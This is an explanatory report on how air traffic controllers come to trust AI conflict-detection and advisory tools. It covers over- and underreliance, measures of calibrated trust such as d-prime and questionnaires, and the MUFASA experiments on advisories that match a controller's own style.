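# Trust in AI decision support in air traffic control, and what explanations do to it

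## What do controllers decide, and what does AI decision support offer them?

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them in an orderly flow between airports. Licensed controllers provide this service, mostly by radio, and have worked with computers for decades. AI decision support is software that predicts where aircraft will come too close to each other or where traffic will build up, and in some versions proposes what to do about it. The controller stays responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so the software's usefulness depends both on the quality of its output and on what controllers do with it, which depends partly on how much they trust it. Many researchers hope that explanations of why the software produced a given output will help controllers judge when to trust it.

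### One conflict, from detection to clearance

Separation is the minimum distance controllers must keep between aircraft. In en-route airspace, where flights climb, cruise and begin their descent, it is commonly 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either is enough. The figures vary with place and equipment. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the horizontal minimum at 5 nautical miles for most en-route traffic, 3 for much of the airspace around airports and 2.5 for some aircraft lined up on final approach.

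A conflict is a predicted loss of separation. Two aircraft 100 miles apart can be in conflict if their present paths will bring them too close in 15 minutes. The distance at the closest point of approach is the smallest distance the two will reach if both continue as planned. If it is less than the required minimum separation plus a small buffer, and nothing guarantees vertical separation, the controller has to act.

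Finding pairs of aircraft that might conflict takes up much of an en-route controller's attention. *The Area Controller*, an article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, describes a loop of scanning, planning and executing that runs until the controller hands over the position, normally after an hour or two. Controllers spend a second or two on each aircraft per scan and try not to leave any unattended for more than a minute. According to SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, they normally look first for aircraft at the same level, discard the pairs that plainly will not meet, and then take measurements for the remaining pairs.

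The same article gives the example of PRE0405, which is 100 nautical miles from the point where its path crosses that of REK0365. It flies at 400 knots, so it will arrive in 15 minutes. REK0365 has 120 miles to go, and at the same speed it would be a comfortable 20 miles behind. But it is 60 knots faster and gains a mile every minute, so the gap will be down to 5 miles when PRE0405 reaches the crossing. The gap will then keep shrinking for a short time, because REK0365 is still approaching the crossing point. If the paths met at right angles, the aircraft would be closest about 22 seconds later, at roughly 3.3 miles apart.

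Now the controller chooses an aircraft and a manoeuvre. SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* sets out the options and what each one costs:

- A change of level by 1,000 feet for a few minutes solves a crossing conflict, provided the neighbouring level is free. Aircraft in the cruise often cannot climb, and descending wastes fuel.
- A change of speed disturbs the flight least but needs time to work. Taking 20 knots off REK0365 now would add 5 miles to the gap by the time PRE0405 crosses.
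- A change of heading, which controllers call vectoring, works in almost any geometry but usually lengthens the flight. In a crossing conflict the usual candidate is the aircraft that will reach the crossing second.
- A direct route to a later point can shorten the flight, though it may need the agreement of the next sector's controller and may create a new conflict there.

How a controller resolves a conflict depends on its geometry, the wind, the aircraft types and how busy the controller is. Two competent controllers can solve the same conflict differently, which makes it harder to judge software that proposes a solution.

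Most en-route sectors have a team of two. A planner controller works out solutions and telephones neighbouring sectors, while an executive controller radios instructions, called clearances, to the pilots, who read them back. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in US air traffic control, pointed out that pilots sometimes read back a clearance incorrectly and controllers sometimes miss the error. So the controller checks that REK0365 turns, and tells the crew to resume their own navigation once the two aircraft are clear of each other.

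Detecting conflicts, the first of these steps, is arguably the hardest part of the job, according to SKYbrary's article on detection. Once noticed, a conflict is usually easy to solve. Controllers miss conflicts when a strong wind misleads them about which aircraft is faster, when free routing removes the familiar crossing points, or when a colleague hands over a position without mentioning a problem that is minutes away.

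### Time pressure in the tower, on approach and en route

Only en-route controllers typically have fifteen minutes' notice. A tower controller, who handles the runway and taxiways, works mostly by looking out of the window. SKYbrary's *The Tower Controller* describes a quick scan of the runway just before each take-off or landing clearance. After that, the controller avoids talking to the crew unless something is seriously wrong. This leaves little time to read a proposal on a screen, let alone the reasons for it.

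Approach controllers sequence arrivals and direct departures in the airspace around an airport. Their aircraft constantly climb, descend and change speed, at spacings not much above the minimum. The National Research Council estimated the load in a busy sector at 10 to 15 aircraft at once. It described approach work as more tactical, with conflicts that arise suddenly, and en-route work as more strategic, with longer-range plans. An en-route flight that crosses no other aircraft's path may need only two radio calls. En-route controllers therefore have time to consider advice, at least when traffic is light, which helps explain why so much research on advisory tools concerns en-route control.

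### The tools and their status in late 2026

The oldest automated aid is the alert. Short-term conflict alert uses radar tracks to warn of an imminent loss of separation. The National Research Council was already describing its blinking labels and audible alarms in 1997. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, says such safety nets give up to two minutes' warning and expects the controller to assess the situation immediately. Designers have to balance missed conflicts against false alarms, which is hardest near airports, where aircraft turn often and fly closer together.

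Conflict prediction tools cover a longer period. Medium-term conflict detection automatically compares the planned trajectories of all aircraft and marks the pairs that it predicts will come too close. A tactical controller tool calculates how close two aircraft will come when the controller selects them, and a what-if probe tests a clearance before the controller issues it. Controllers use all of these in daily operations. The tools calculate from flight plans, radar tracks and models of aircraft performance, using methods that engineers specified, and they can be wrong. SKYbrary's *Closest Point of Approach (CPA)* warns that medium-term detection is unreliable if nobody has updated the trajectory, and that the tactical tool is unreliable if one of the aircraft is about to turn or change speed significantly.

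An advisory is a specific action that a tool proposes, such as a heading change for one aircraft, whereas a prediction leaves the solution to the controller. Advisories, too, exist without machine learning, since some tactical controller tools already suggest a heading. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced Conflict Detection and Resolution Support Tools Ease Complex Traffic Management Tasks* describes controllers trying a richer set of aids in simulations and in a shadow-mode trial, which runs a tool alongside live traffic without letting it affect that traffic. It reports better situation awareness (knowing what is happening in the traffic, what it means and what comes next) and larger separation margins.

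Machine learning is used in projects such as MAHALO, a European study that trained a hybrid system to detect and resolve en-route conflicts and tested it with controllers. Its coordinator, Stefano Bonelli, says current AI models lack the accuracy aviation demands, in *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an article on CORDIS, the EU's site for research results. According to the article, AI is not yet used in air traffic control. That is out of date for planning traffic flows but still fairly accurate for keeping aircraft separated.

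Flow planning means adjusting routes and departure times so that no sector or airport receives more traffic than it can handle. Computers have long supported this work. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) described a tool that began scheduling arrivals about 45 minutes before final approach. The current American system is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which the FAA describes as AI-supported. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the agency extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres in November 2026. The system combines about 200 streams of data to predict congestion. FAA specialists review its output and send recommendations to the national command centre, which forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act.

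In AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had described a controller receiving a notice that a slight change of path would remove a conflict up to two hours ahead, but the workflow that Ryan describes puts several people between the software and the controller. It is also unclear how much of SMART is machine learning. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, lists what the software will predict but not what kind of model it will use.

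The most autonomous systems are agents, programs that control a whole sector and issue the clearances themselves, though only in simulation. Project Bluebird, a British partnership between the air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has built several. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed controllers two of them, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon searches for the best combination of plans for many aircraft at once.

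*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes another agent, Mallard, which is rule-based and designed for airspace with fixed parallel lanes. Every few seconds, Mallard draws up the most efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates the next hour, varying the wind and the pilots' response times and including a 15-minute loss of radio contact. If two aircraft come too close in the simulation, it picks a remedy from a list based on controllers' own methods, adds it to the plan and simulates the whole sector again to check that the remedy hasn't caused trouble elsewhere. It issues clearances only from a plan that passes. So far it has been tested in simplified scenarios.

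These tools are all called AI, but they work in different ways. Hawk and Mallard apply rules that people wrote. Other researchers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error over many simulated flights. Kent and colleagues report that these agents handle large problems well but tend to issue streams of tiny heading and speed corrections that no pilot could comfortably follow by radio. They also see a significant gap between how well the agents perform in simulation and the safety assurance that live use requires.

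### Why a learned model is hard to inspect

An engineer can read and question a rule such as "if two aircraft at the same level will pass within 5 miles, turn the one that arrives second", and can find cases it doesn't cover. If the program makes a bad proposal, the engineer can trace which rule produced it and from what data.

A neural network, the usual form of learned model, has no such lines to read. It turns its inputs (positions, speeds, levels) into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers in that chain slightly, example after example, until the outputs are good. Anyone with access can print out every number, but no single number represents "overtaking" or "headwind"; whatever the network has learned about overtaking is spread across thousands of them. Bonelli considers it nearly impossible to inspect and certify each one. Testing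 the network on many traffic situations shows how often it is right in similar situations, but does not give the reason for today's proposal or guarantee that the next one will be right. People therefore call such a model a black box.

Systems that don't use learning can also be hard to interpret. Falcon works by optimisation, and the controllers who watched it found its behaviour harder to interpret than Hawk's because it adjusts the plans of many flights together.

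Explainable AI refers to methods that give people usable information about why an AI system produced a particular output. Some designers build systems whose reasoning a person can follow. In Mallard, for example, each clearance traces back to a known type of conflict and a known remedy. Other designers leave the model opaque and add a second method that estimates what drove its output. The explanation a controller sees might be as simple as a coloured circle around the aircraft that made a turn necessary. Transparency is a broader term for how much a system or its display shows about its aims, reasoning, limits and expected results.

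### Following a wrong advisory, ignoring a right one

Suppose PRE0405 has turned to avoid a thunderstorm and nobody has entered its new route. A tool that works from the old route proposes sending REK0365 through a gap that no longer exists. The controller, who is busy and has seen the tool get a hundred such proposals right, shows overreliance by issuing the clearance.

Suppose a Boeing 737 is following an Airbus A380 towards a point where their tracks cross, and a tool advises turning the 737. The controller knows that the A380 is normally faster, assumes the advisory is another false alarm and dismisses it. But the aircraft are on different tracks in a very strong wind, which can give a 737 the higher ground speed, according to SKYbrary's article on detection. The gap is closing, and the controller has rejected a correct advisory, an error known as underreliance. The controller may still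 notice the conflict on the next scan or through the short-term alert, but only in time for a late and more abrupt manoeuvre.

Anything that makes controllers more willing to accept advisories will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, unless it also helps them tell correct advisories from incorrect ones.

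## What is well-placed trust, and how is it measured?

Pilots, ships' crews and factory operators relied too much or too little on automation long before air traffic control used machine learning. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, sorted what people do with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is choosing to switch it on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead operators to miss a failure or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often caused by false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without considering how people will cope with the result.

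Later researchers, such as Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), apply "misuse" and "disuse" to single pieces of advice, as the REK0365 and A380 examples did with "overreliance" and "underreliance". An experimenter can count both errors if someone knows which advice was correct.

Misuse and disuse of automation can have causes other than misplaced trust. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, identified three causes. Operators may not realise that they could do the task either with the automation or by hand, they may misjudge which would serve them better, or they may judge correctly and still choose the worse option. Trust mainly affects the second of these.

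### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), is the usual starting point for defining trust in this field. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A controller with time to recalculate every trajectory would not need to trust the tool. With REK0365 closing on the crossing point, the controller doesn't have that time, and a mistake would bring two aircraft too close together.

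Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, which comes between beliefs and intentions in a chain that ends in action. A controller may believe, for example, that a tool's headings have worked all week. That belief supports trust, which contributes to an intention to use the next heading, and the intention may lead the controller to issue the clearance. After trust has formed, workload, perceived risk and confidence in one's own skill also shape the intention, and lack of time can prevent the action. Some researchers define trust as the intention or the action itself. Lee and See object that this mixes up the effects of trust with the effects of these other influences. By such a definition, a controller who accepts an advisory only because three pilots are calling at once would count as trusting it.

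Trust in automation can rest on beliefs about three things. *Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliably it has done it. *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A controller who knows a tool only by its record has little other reason to trust it after a bad advisory. A black-box model makes the process hard to judge.

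Lee and See consider trust well placed when it matches what the automation can do, and they call this match calibration. Trust that exceeds the tool's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Overall calibration isn't sufficient, so they also consider how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability (resolution) and whether it applies to particular functions and moments (specificity). A controller who trusts a tool equally in calm weather and among thunderstorms may have the right amount of trust on average, but too little in calm weather and too much in storms.

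Controllers' views of a tool can differ by function. In *Feasibility study of Flight Centric Mode of Operations* (Martins, Finck and colleagues, 2019), eleven controllers handled simulated high-altitude traffic over Hungary. Most agreed that the software predicted conflicts correctly, but they were much less happy with the resolutions it proposed. They wanted fewer of them, and wanted them to be more efficient and realistic.

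Experience does not always correct misplaced trust. Operators who distrust automation tend not to use it, so they see little that could change their minds. Those who trust it tend to watch it less, so they may miss its occasional faults and trust it more. Distrust should be easier to correct with advisory tools, because controllers see the tool's proposals whether or not they follow them.

### Trust, reliance, acceptance and performance

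Reliance is what an operator does with a tool's output, and it can change while trust stays the same. In late 2000, researchers watched twenty Scandinavian and German controllers in a simulation run by EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation. Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003) reported in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* that some controllers didn't use a medium-term conflict detection tool because they doubted its reliability, while others didn't use it because it didn't help them, a difference that a log of who opened the tool would not have shown.

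People can also rely on automation they have little trust in. Lee and See cite experiments in which operators with low confidence in their own ability were more inclined to hand control to the automation. In other work they describe, people rejected advice from automated aids more readily than advice from humans, even though they said they preferred the automated aids.

Acceptance can mean being willing to have a tool in the operations room, or agreeing to a particular advisory. A controller may accept a tool in the first sense and still turn down half of its advisories. Agreeing to an advisory also doesn't always mean relying on it. If the controller had already decided to turn REK0365 ten degrees left and the tool then proposes the same turn, the controller will agree, but the tool didn't influence the decision.

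Performance, meaning how well the traffic is handled, depends on all of this and on the controller's skill. One controller told Goillau and colleagues that skilled people can compensate for a poor system well enough to get good results. Safe traffic is therefore weak evidence that trust in a tool was well placed. Rising trust can also lower performance if it leads a controller to accept more advisories and the extra ones are mostly wrong.

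### Two hundred advisories

Suppose a tool issues the same 200 advisories to three controllers, and 180 are right and 20 are wrong. A right decision means accepting a right advisory or rejecting a wrong one.

| Controller | Right advisories accepted (of 180) | Wrong advisories accepted (of 20) | Overall acceptance rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 100% | 180 (90%) |
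| B | 162 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 90% | 164 (82%) |
| C | 171 (95%) | 5 (25%) | 88% | 186 (93%) |

Controller B's trust is well calibrated, because the tool is right 90% of the time and B accepts 90% of its advisories. But B is as likely to reject a right advisory as a wrong one, and could have got the same result by rejecting every tenth advisory unread. B rejects 18 right advisories and only 2 wrong ones, so even Controller A, who accepts everything, makes more right decisions. Controller C accepts almost as many advisories as B but rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. C is better at discrimination, the ability to accept right advisories and reject wrong ones case by case.

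Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that deals with telling signals from noise, provides a measure of it. Suppose each advisory gives the controller some impression of how sound it is. Right advisories look sounder on average, but the two kinds overlap. The controller accepts whatever looks sounder than some personal threshold. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advisories make, in standard deviations. If *H* is the share of right advisories accepted and *F* the share of wrong ones accepted, then

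*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Half the curve lies below 0, so *z*(0.50) = 0. For C, *z*(0.95) is 1.64 and *z*(0.25) is −0.67, so *d′* is about 2.3. For B, *H* and *F* are equal and *d′* is 0.

The threshold has its own measure, response bias:

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A negative *c* means the controller leans towards agreeing. B's is about −1.3 and C's about −0.5. If C became more willing to agree without getting better at spotting errors, *c* would fall further and *d′* would stay the same. C might then accept about 176 right advisories and 8 wrong ones. The number of right decisions would rise from 186 to 188, because right advisories are much more common, but C would also accept three more wrong advisories. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is. In air traffic control,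 rejecting a right advisory often creates some extra work, whereas accepting a wrong one can lead to a loss of separation.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports such a shift in students who chose between uncrewed vehicles with a computer's advice. For some of the students, the software labelled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students accepted correct advice more often when it was labelled "highly" rather than "somewhat" confident (91% against 87%), but they also rejected wrong advice less often (64% against 74%). The label changed *c* but had little effect on *d′*.

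*d′* cannot be calculated for Controller A, because *z* is infinite when a rate is 100%. The usual remedy, which Tatasciore and colleagues also applied, is to count half an advisory as having gone the other way. This changes A's rates to 99.7% and 97.5% and gives a *d′* of about 0.8, which looks like skill even though A never rejected an advisory. The value is above zero only because there were more right advisories than wrong ones. Reports of *d′* should therefore include both acceptance rates.

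### What questionnaires can show

The simplest way to find out whether controllers trust a tool is to ask them. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used scale for this in 2000. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in an online collection of questionnaires for research on people and robots, lists the scale's twelve statements. Respondents rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Some statements fit a conflict detection tool well, such as "The system is dependable". Others, such as "The system is deceptive", seem to have been written with a person in mind. "I am familiar with the system" concerns experience as much as trust.

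A scale may also fail to measure what its designers meant by trust. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in the same collection, reviews another scale, whose designers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what the automation does. The reviewers judged that the final items do not capture that definition. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) describes a more systematic approach that started with 21 items, seven each for performance, process and purpose, so a low score could indicate what people distrust about the automation.

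Few of these instruments were made for controllers. Mercer, Hunt and Martin (2014), in *Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment*, found no validated scale that had been tested on controllers, and began modifying the one by Jian and colleagues. EUROCONTROL had already developed its own, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI). SHAPE stands for Solutions for Human-Automation Partnerships in European ATM (air traffic management). Goillau and colleagues, who developed the index, chose not to use the Jian scale partly because they thought its emotional wording might put controllers off a tool.

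The early version of SATI asked for an overall level of trust, as a percentage, before and after a simulation run. It then broke trust down into reliability, accuracy, understanding, faith, liking, familiarity and robustness, and asked how trust was divided among the tools, colleagues and pilots. Goillau and colleagues tried it on four controllers in one simulation and on the twenty in the other. All of them completed it, but the larger group objected that trust was a matter of yes or no, and that a trust level of 57% was meaningless. They thought *confidence* came in degrees. The researchers put these two views to them as statements, and 78% agreed with each. Two experienced former controllers took the same view, and wanted to drop the question about faith because they saw no place in their work for faith in the unknown.

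The psychologists who write trust scales treat trust as a quantity, while at least some controllers answer as if the question were about confidence, which affects how to read their scores. Yes-or-no trust may also be partly a professional manner of speaking. The same controllers said they monitored some colleagues, systems and pilots more closely than others, which looks like trust in degrees.

The SATI scores did respond to events. They were low in the second simulation, which had suffered technical failures the week before, but controllers may have distrusted either the conflict detection tool or the simulator around it. The researchers concluded that each tool needs its own questionnaire, because controllers otherwise tend to rate a whole system by its least trusted part. When they reported in 2003, nobody had checked the scores against traffic handled or use of the tools. According to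 *SHAPE*, EUROCONTROL's summary of the project, the agency revised the index in 2007 and offers it for both simulations and operational trials.

Every trust questionnaire has two limits. First, trust ratings and reliability are measured on different scales, so 5 out of 7 can't be called too high or too low for a tool that is right 90% of the time. Researchers can only vary the reliability and see whether the ratings change with it. Second, a rating given at the end of a run covers all its advisories together, so researchers can't tell from it whether the controller doubted the wrong ones, and B and C might give identical answers.

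### What behaviour, gaze and brain activity can show

Recording which advisories controllers accept captures their decisions more directly, and is the only one of these measures that yields *d′*. Researchers must first set a rule for what counts as a correct advisory. This is harder in air traffic control than in a laboratory task with two options, because several manoeuvres may solve the same conflict. A controller who chooses a descent over an equally safe left turn suggested by the tool has rejected a correct advisory, but has hardly made an error. It also helps to know what controllers would have done unaided, because otherwise the count of acceptances includes all the cases where they would have chosen the same action without the tool.

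Modifications are more informative than simple acceptances or rejections, but harder to score. If the tool proposes a 20-degree turn and the controller issues a 15-degree one, the controller has accepted the choice of aircraft and manoeuvre but changed the size. One researcher might score that as acceptance and another as rejection. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the aircraft, the type of manoeuvre and its size separately.

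The time between an advisory appearing and the controller's decision can suggest how much the controller checked it. Goillau and colleagues proposed response time as a possible sign of trust. But a quick acceptance could equally mean that the conflict was simple or the controller was in a hurry, and a slow one might only mean that a pilot called in the middle. The measure is more useful when researchers compare response times for right and wrong advisories of similar difficulty. A controller who takes longer over the wrong ones has probably noticed something, even if they accept them.

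Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long. Unlike a questionnaire or a log of clicks, it can establish whether a controller looked at both aircraft before accepting a turn. It may also help measure trust, because people tend to monitor highly trusted automation less, according to a finding that Lee and See cite. But a controller can look at an aircraft label without taking in the information on it. Less looking isn't necessarily a sign of excessive trust, either. Goillau and colleagues mention a demonstration that it would be rational never to monitor a perfectly reliable system. Gaze data therefore need to be interpreted alongside the tool's actual reliability and whatever else required the controller's attention at the time.

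Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Researchers divide the signal into frequency bands and combine them into an index, commonly of workload or engagement. For example, slow theta waves over the front of the head tend to strengthen with mental effort, while the somewhat faster alpha waves further back tend to weaken. Researchers can track the index continuously without interrupting the controller with questions, but it isn't specific to trust. Mental effort may rise because the controller is checking a doubtful advisory or because the traffic is difficult. Researchers can train a classifier to detect a pattern for trust, but they must first label the training examples as trusting or not, usually from a questionnaire or behaviour, and the classifier inherits the faults of those labels. Controllers also speak and move their eyes throughout the day, which produces electrical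 signals that contaminate the recording.

### Why the tool has to be wrong sometimes

Many trials use a tool that gives only right advice, often because the researchers want opinions on a new display. Such a trial can reveal underreliance, since every rejection is an instance of it, but not overreliance. Without the 20 wrong advisories in the example, A accepts 100%, C 95% and B 90%, so the controller who never checks anything scores best. *F* has no value, so researchers cannot calculate *d′* or *c*. Calibration cannot be measured either, because with no wrong advice and no change in reliability, any rise in trust or acceptance looks like progress, and researchers cannot tell whether it would have stopped at the right point.

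Including a few errors only partly solves the problem. C accepted 5 of 20 wrong advisories, but with so few cases, C's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. That uncertainty alone puts *d′* between roughly 1.7 and 2.9. The problem is worse with realistic tools. When Goillau and colleagues asked controllers how reliable a tool must be before they would use it, just over half were willing to name a minimum, which they put between 99.95% and 100%. A tool that is right 99.95% of the time gives one wrong advisory in 2,000, so it would take 40,000 advisories to collect 20 errors.

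Experimenters therefore make their tools less reliable than any controller would tolerate. Tatasciore and colleagues built one that was wrong a quarter of the time, partly to produce enough errors to analyse. People who see errors that often are probably more watchful than they would be with a tool that rarely fails, so these experiments may overestimate how many rare errors controllers would catch at work. Leaving out the rest of the controller's job probably has the same effect. In research that Lee and See review, operators who only monitored the automation caught almost all its failures, while those who also had other tasks caught fewer.

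## Which characteristics of controllers affect their trust?

Two controllers can trust the same tool to different degrees, even when it gives them the same advisories. Researchers have studied whether the difference is explained by controllers' confidence in their own skill, how they solve conflicts, their attitude to automation in general, their workload, their experience, and their age. Most of these studies recorded which advisories people accepted, and fewer measured trust.

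### Confidence in one's own skill

People seem to weigh their trust in a tool against their confidence in themselves. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis on how controllers respond to advisories, reviews research in which people preferred automation when they trusted it more than their own ability, and worked by hand when they didn't. People also judge automation more strictly than themselves. In one of the reviewed experiments, in which students planned drives through a city, an automated aid's mistakes reduced their trust in it more than their own mistakes reduced their self-confidence.

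Most of these experiments used students doing unfamiliar tasks. Controllers have years of practice at theirs, so it is plausible that the comparison would favour the tool less often, but this is still a prediction.

Comparing their own ability with the tool's can also mislead controllers who judge both accurately. A controller who handles 95% of conflicts well is right to feel more capable than a tool that handles 90% well. But the tool may be right about some of the conflicts that the controller gets wrong, and knowing who is better on average doesn't help the controller identify them.

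### Strategic conformance

A controller often has a solution in mind before an advisory appears and can compare the two directly. Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn called the match between them strategic conformance, which they defined as how closely an automated system's way of solving problems fits the individual operator's own. This covers both the solution and the reasoning behind it. Controllers see only the solution and infer the reasoning, but a tool can reach a controller's preferred solution by a completely different method. This is why Westin, Borst and colleagues wrote of an "apparent" match in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*.

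Suppose aircraft A and B are flying at the same speed and level on paths that cross at a right angle, and would reach the crossing at the same moment. The controller can turn A behind B, turn B behind A, turn one to pass in front, or turn both slightly. Under international right-of-way rules, the aircraft with the other on its right gives way. Controllers often disregard this rule and turn either aircraft behind the other, because that leaves them little to monitor. Others turn both, to share the detour. Software that minimises extra distance or fuel could suggest any of these solutions, depending on how its designers weighted the criteria.

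The tool might propose turning aircraft A in front of B when the controller was about to turn B behind A. Both solutions are safe, but the controller has already checked their own against the surrounding traffic and would have to check the tool's from scratch, then monitor it for longer. Rejecting the tool's solution may be sensible and need not involve distrust. But a controller who keeps seeing unfamiliar solutions may conclude that the tool's reasoning is poor and ignore it when it is needed.

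### The MUFASA experiment

In the MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation) project, Westin and colleagues used recordings to simulate a tool that solved conflicts as a particular controller would, because nobody could build such a tool when they began. The 16 participants came from the Shannon centre in Ireland: twelve en-route controllers, three trainees near the end of their on-the-job training and one tower controller.

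Participants first resolved conflicts unaided in two-minute scenarios, changing only heading and speed. A display showed which headings and speeds were free of conflict. About two weeks later, they faced the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated adviser. The researchers had rotated the scenarios and renamed the waypoints so that participants would not recognise the conflicts. Half of the advisories repeated the participant's own earlier solution, and the other half repeated a colleague's different but workable solution. Participants had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one.

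Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, reported that people accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and answered them faster. The thesis gives the figures:

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% (192 of 256) | 56.6% (145 of 256) |
| Agreement (standardised rating) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
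| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The standardised effect size, which is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across participants, is about 0.8 for acceptance (*F* = 10.6), 1.1 for agreement (*F* = 18.1) and 0.8 for response time (*F* = 9.6). In this design it equals √(*F*/*n*), where *F* is the published test statistic and *n* is the number of participants. By convention 0.8 is a large effect, but with only 16 participants the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance runs from about 6 to 30 percentage points.

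Personal style may not have caused the whole difference. The second kind of advisory, a colleague's solution, had to differ from the participant's own. If most participants solved a conflict one way and a few another, then for most of them their own solution was the popular one and the colleague's was the unpopular one. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of these conflicts favoured some solutions over others, so the colleagues' solutions may have been somewhat worse on average.

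The experiment also provides little evidence about trust. The researchers did not ask participants about it, and told them that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way. This removed most of the uncertainty that makes trust necessary.

Later attempts to repeat the result were small and gave weaker support. Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran two more simulations in Sweden, described in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of 18 in someone else's, a difference that *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* reports as not significant. Five controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories of both kinds, so acceptance was too high for a difference to show. In the larger MAHALO trial, controllers also responded better to advisories closer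 to their own preferences.

### Why did controllers reject their own solutions?

The MUFASA participants rejected 64 of the 256 advisories that repeated their own solutions, or a quarter. (*MUFASA 2*, a project summary from TU Delft, puts the number at 61.) The obvious explanation is that people don't solve the same conflict the same way twice.

To test this, Westin and colleagues had the 14 Swedish participants resolve one disguised right-angle conflict four times. Eleven of them sent their chosen aircraft the same way, behind or in front of the other, at least three times. The researchers called this consistent, but the test is lenient. Someone who tossed a coin each time would pass with a probability of 10/16, so about nine of 14 would pass by chance. All five controllers passed, and the trainees were less consistent.

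Participants were consistent, if at all, in their broad plan. Across all three simulations, Westin found that they varied much more in whether they turned an aircraft left or right, and by how many degrees. They also knew their own habits imperfectly. Seven of the 14 Swedish participants consistently solved one conflict by having aircraft A pass behind B, but none of the 14 chose that solution when asked afterwards which they would prefer, and four chose the reverse.

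A replay could therefore match a participant's last solution without matching what they wanted this time. Participants had also watched the earlier scenario play on after they intervened, and may have learned that their solution wasn't very good. According to the follow-up, some of the MUFASA "replays" were averages of a person's several solutions to a conflict, so participants may have rejected a few solutions they had never used.

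Personalised tools are harder to build for inconsistent controllers, because a program can only learn a controller's style if the controller has one. In a study that Westin and colleagues describe, researchers trained a separate model on each of twelve novices, and the models predicted the more consistent novices better.

### Should a tool imitate its user?

Every MUFASA advisory was safe, so a higher acceptance rate could only appear beneficial. Suppose a tool gave 180 right advisories and 20 wrong ones, and conformance had the same effect on the acceptance of both. Raising acceptance from 57% to 75% would mean accepting about 33 more right advisories, but also 15 wrong ones instead of 11. The controller would be no better at telling them apart. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform.

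The effect could be even larger for wrong advisories. A controller who habitually underestimates strong winds will tend to order turns that are slightly too small. A tool trained on that controller's decisions would propose the same small turns, which would look natural to the one person who is supposed to check them. Westin and colleagues concede that conformance will sometimes reproduce human errors. A tool that solves conflicts differently is more likely to expose such a habit, but it would also lead to more disagreement.

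Personal styles can also conflict with teamwork. Controllers hand over positions to each other and work in pairs, and shared professional standards help them anticipate each other's actions. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), a set of design guidelines from the MAHALO team, recommends taking individual preferences into account but advises against making imitating them the main aim, because this could make the whole system less efficient.

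The researchers' best argument for conformance is that it helps most when a tool is new. Controllers may avoid a tool they don't yet trust, and so miss the experience they may need to trust it. Familiar solutions could encourage them to start using it. Westin and colleagues suggest starting with high conformance and reducing it as trust grows, so that controllers gradually see solutions better than their own.

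This idea is reasonable, but nobody has tested it over the months it would take. Its premise is weaker for advisory tools, because controllers see the tool's proposals whether or not they follow them. In the first phase, controllers would come to trust the tool because it proposes their own solutions, which is poor evidence about the different solutions it proposes later. The plan would be safer if controllers knew when the tool had started to depart from their habits.

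### General readiness to trust automation

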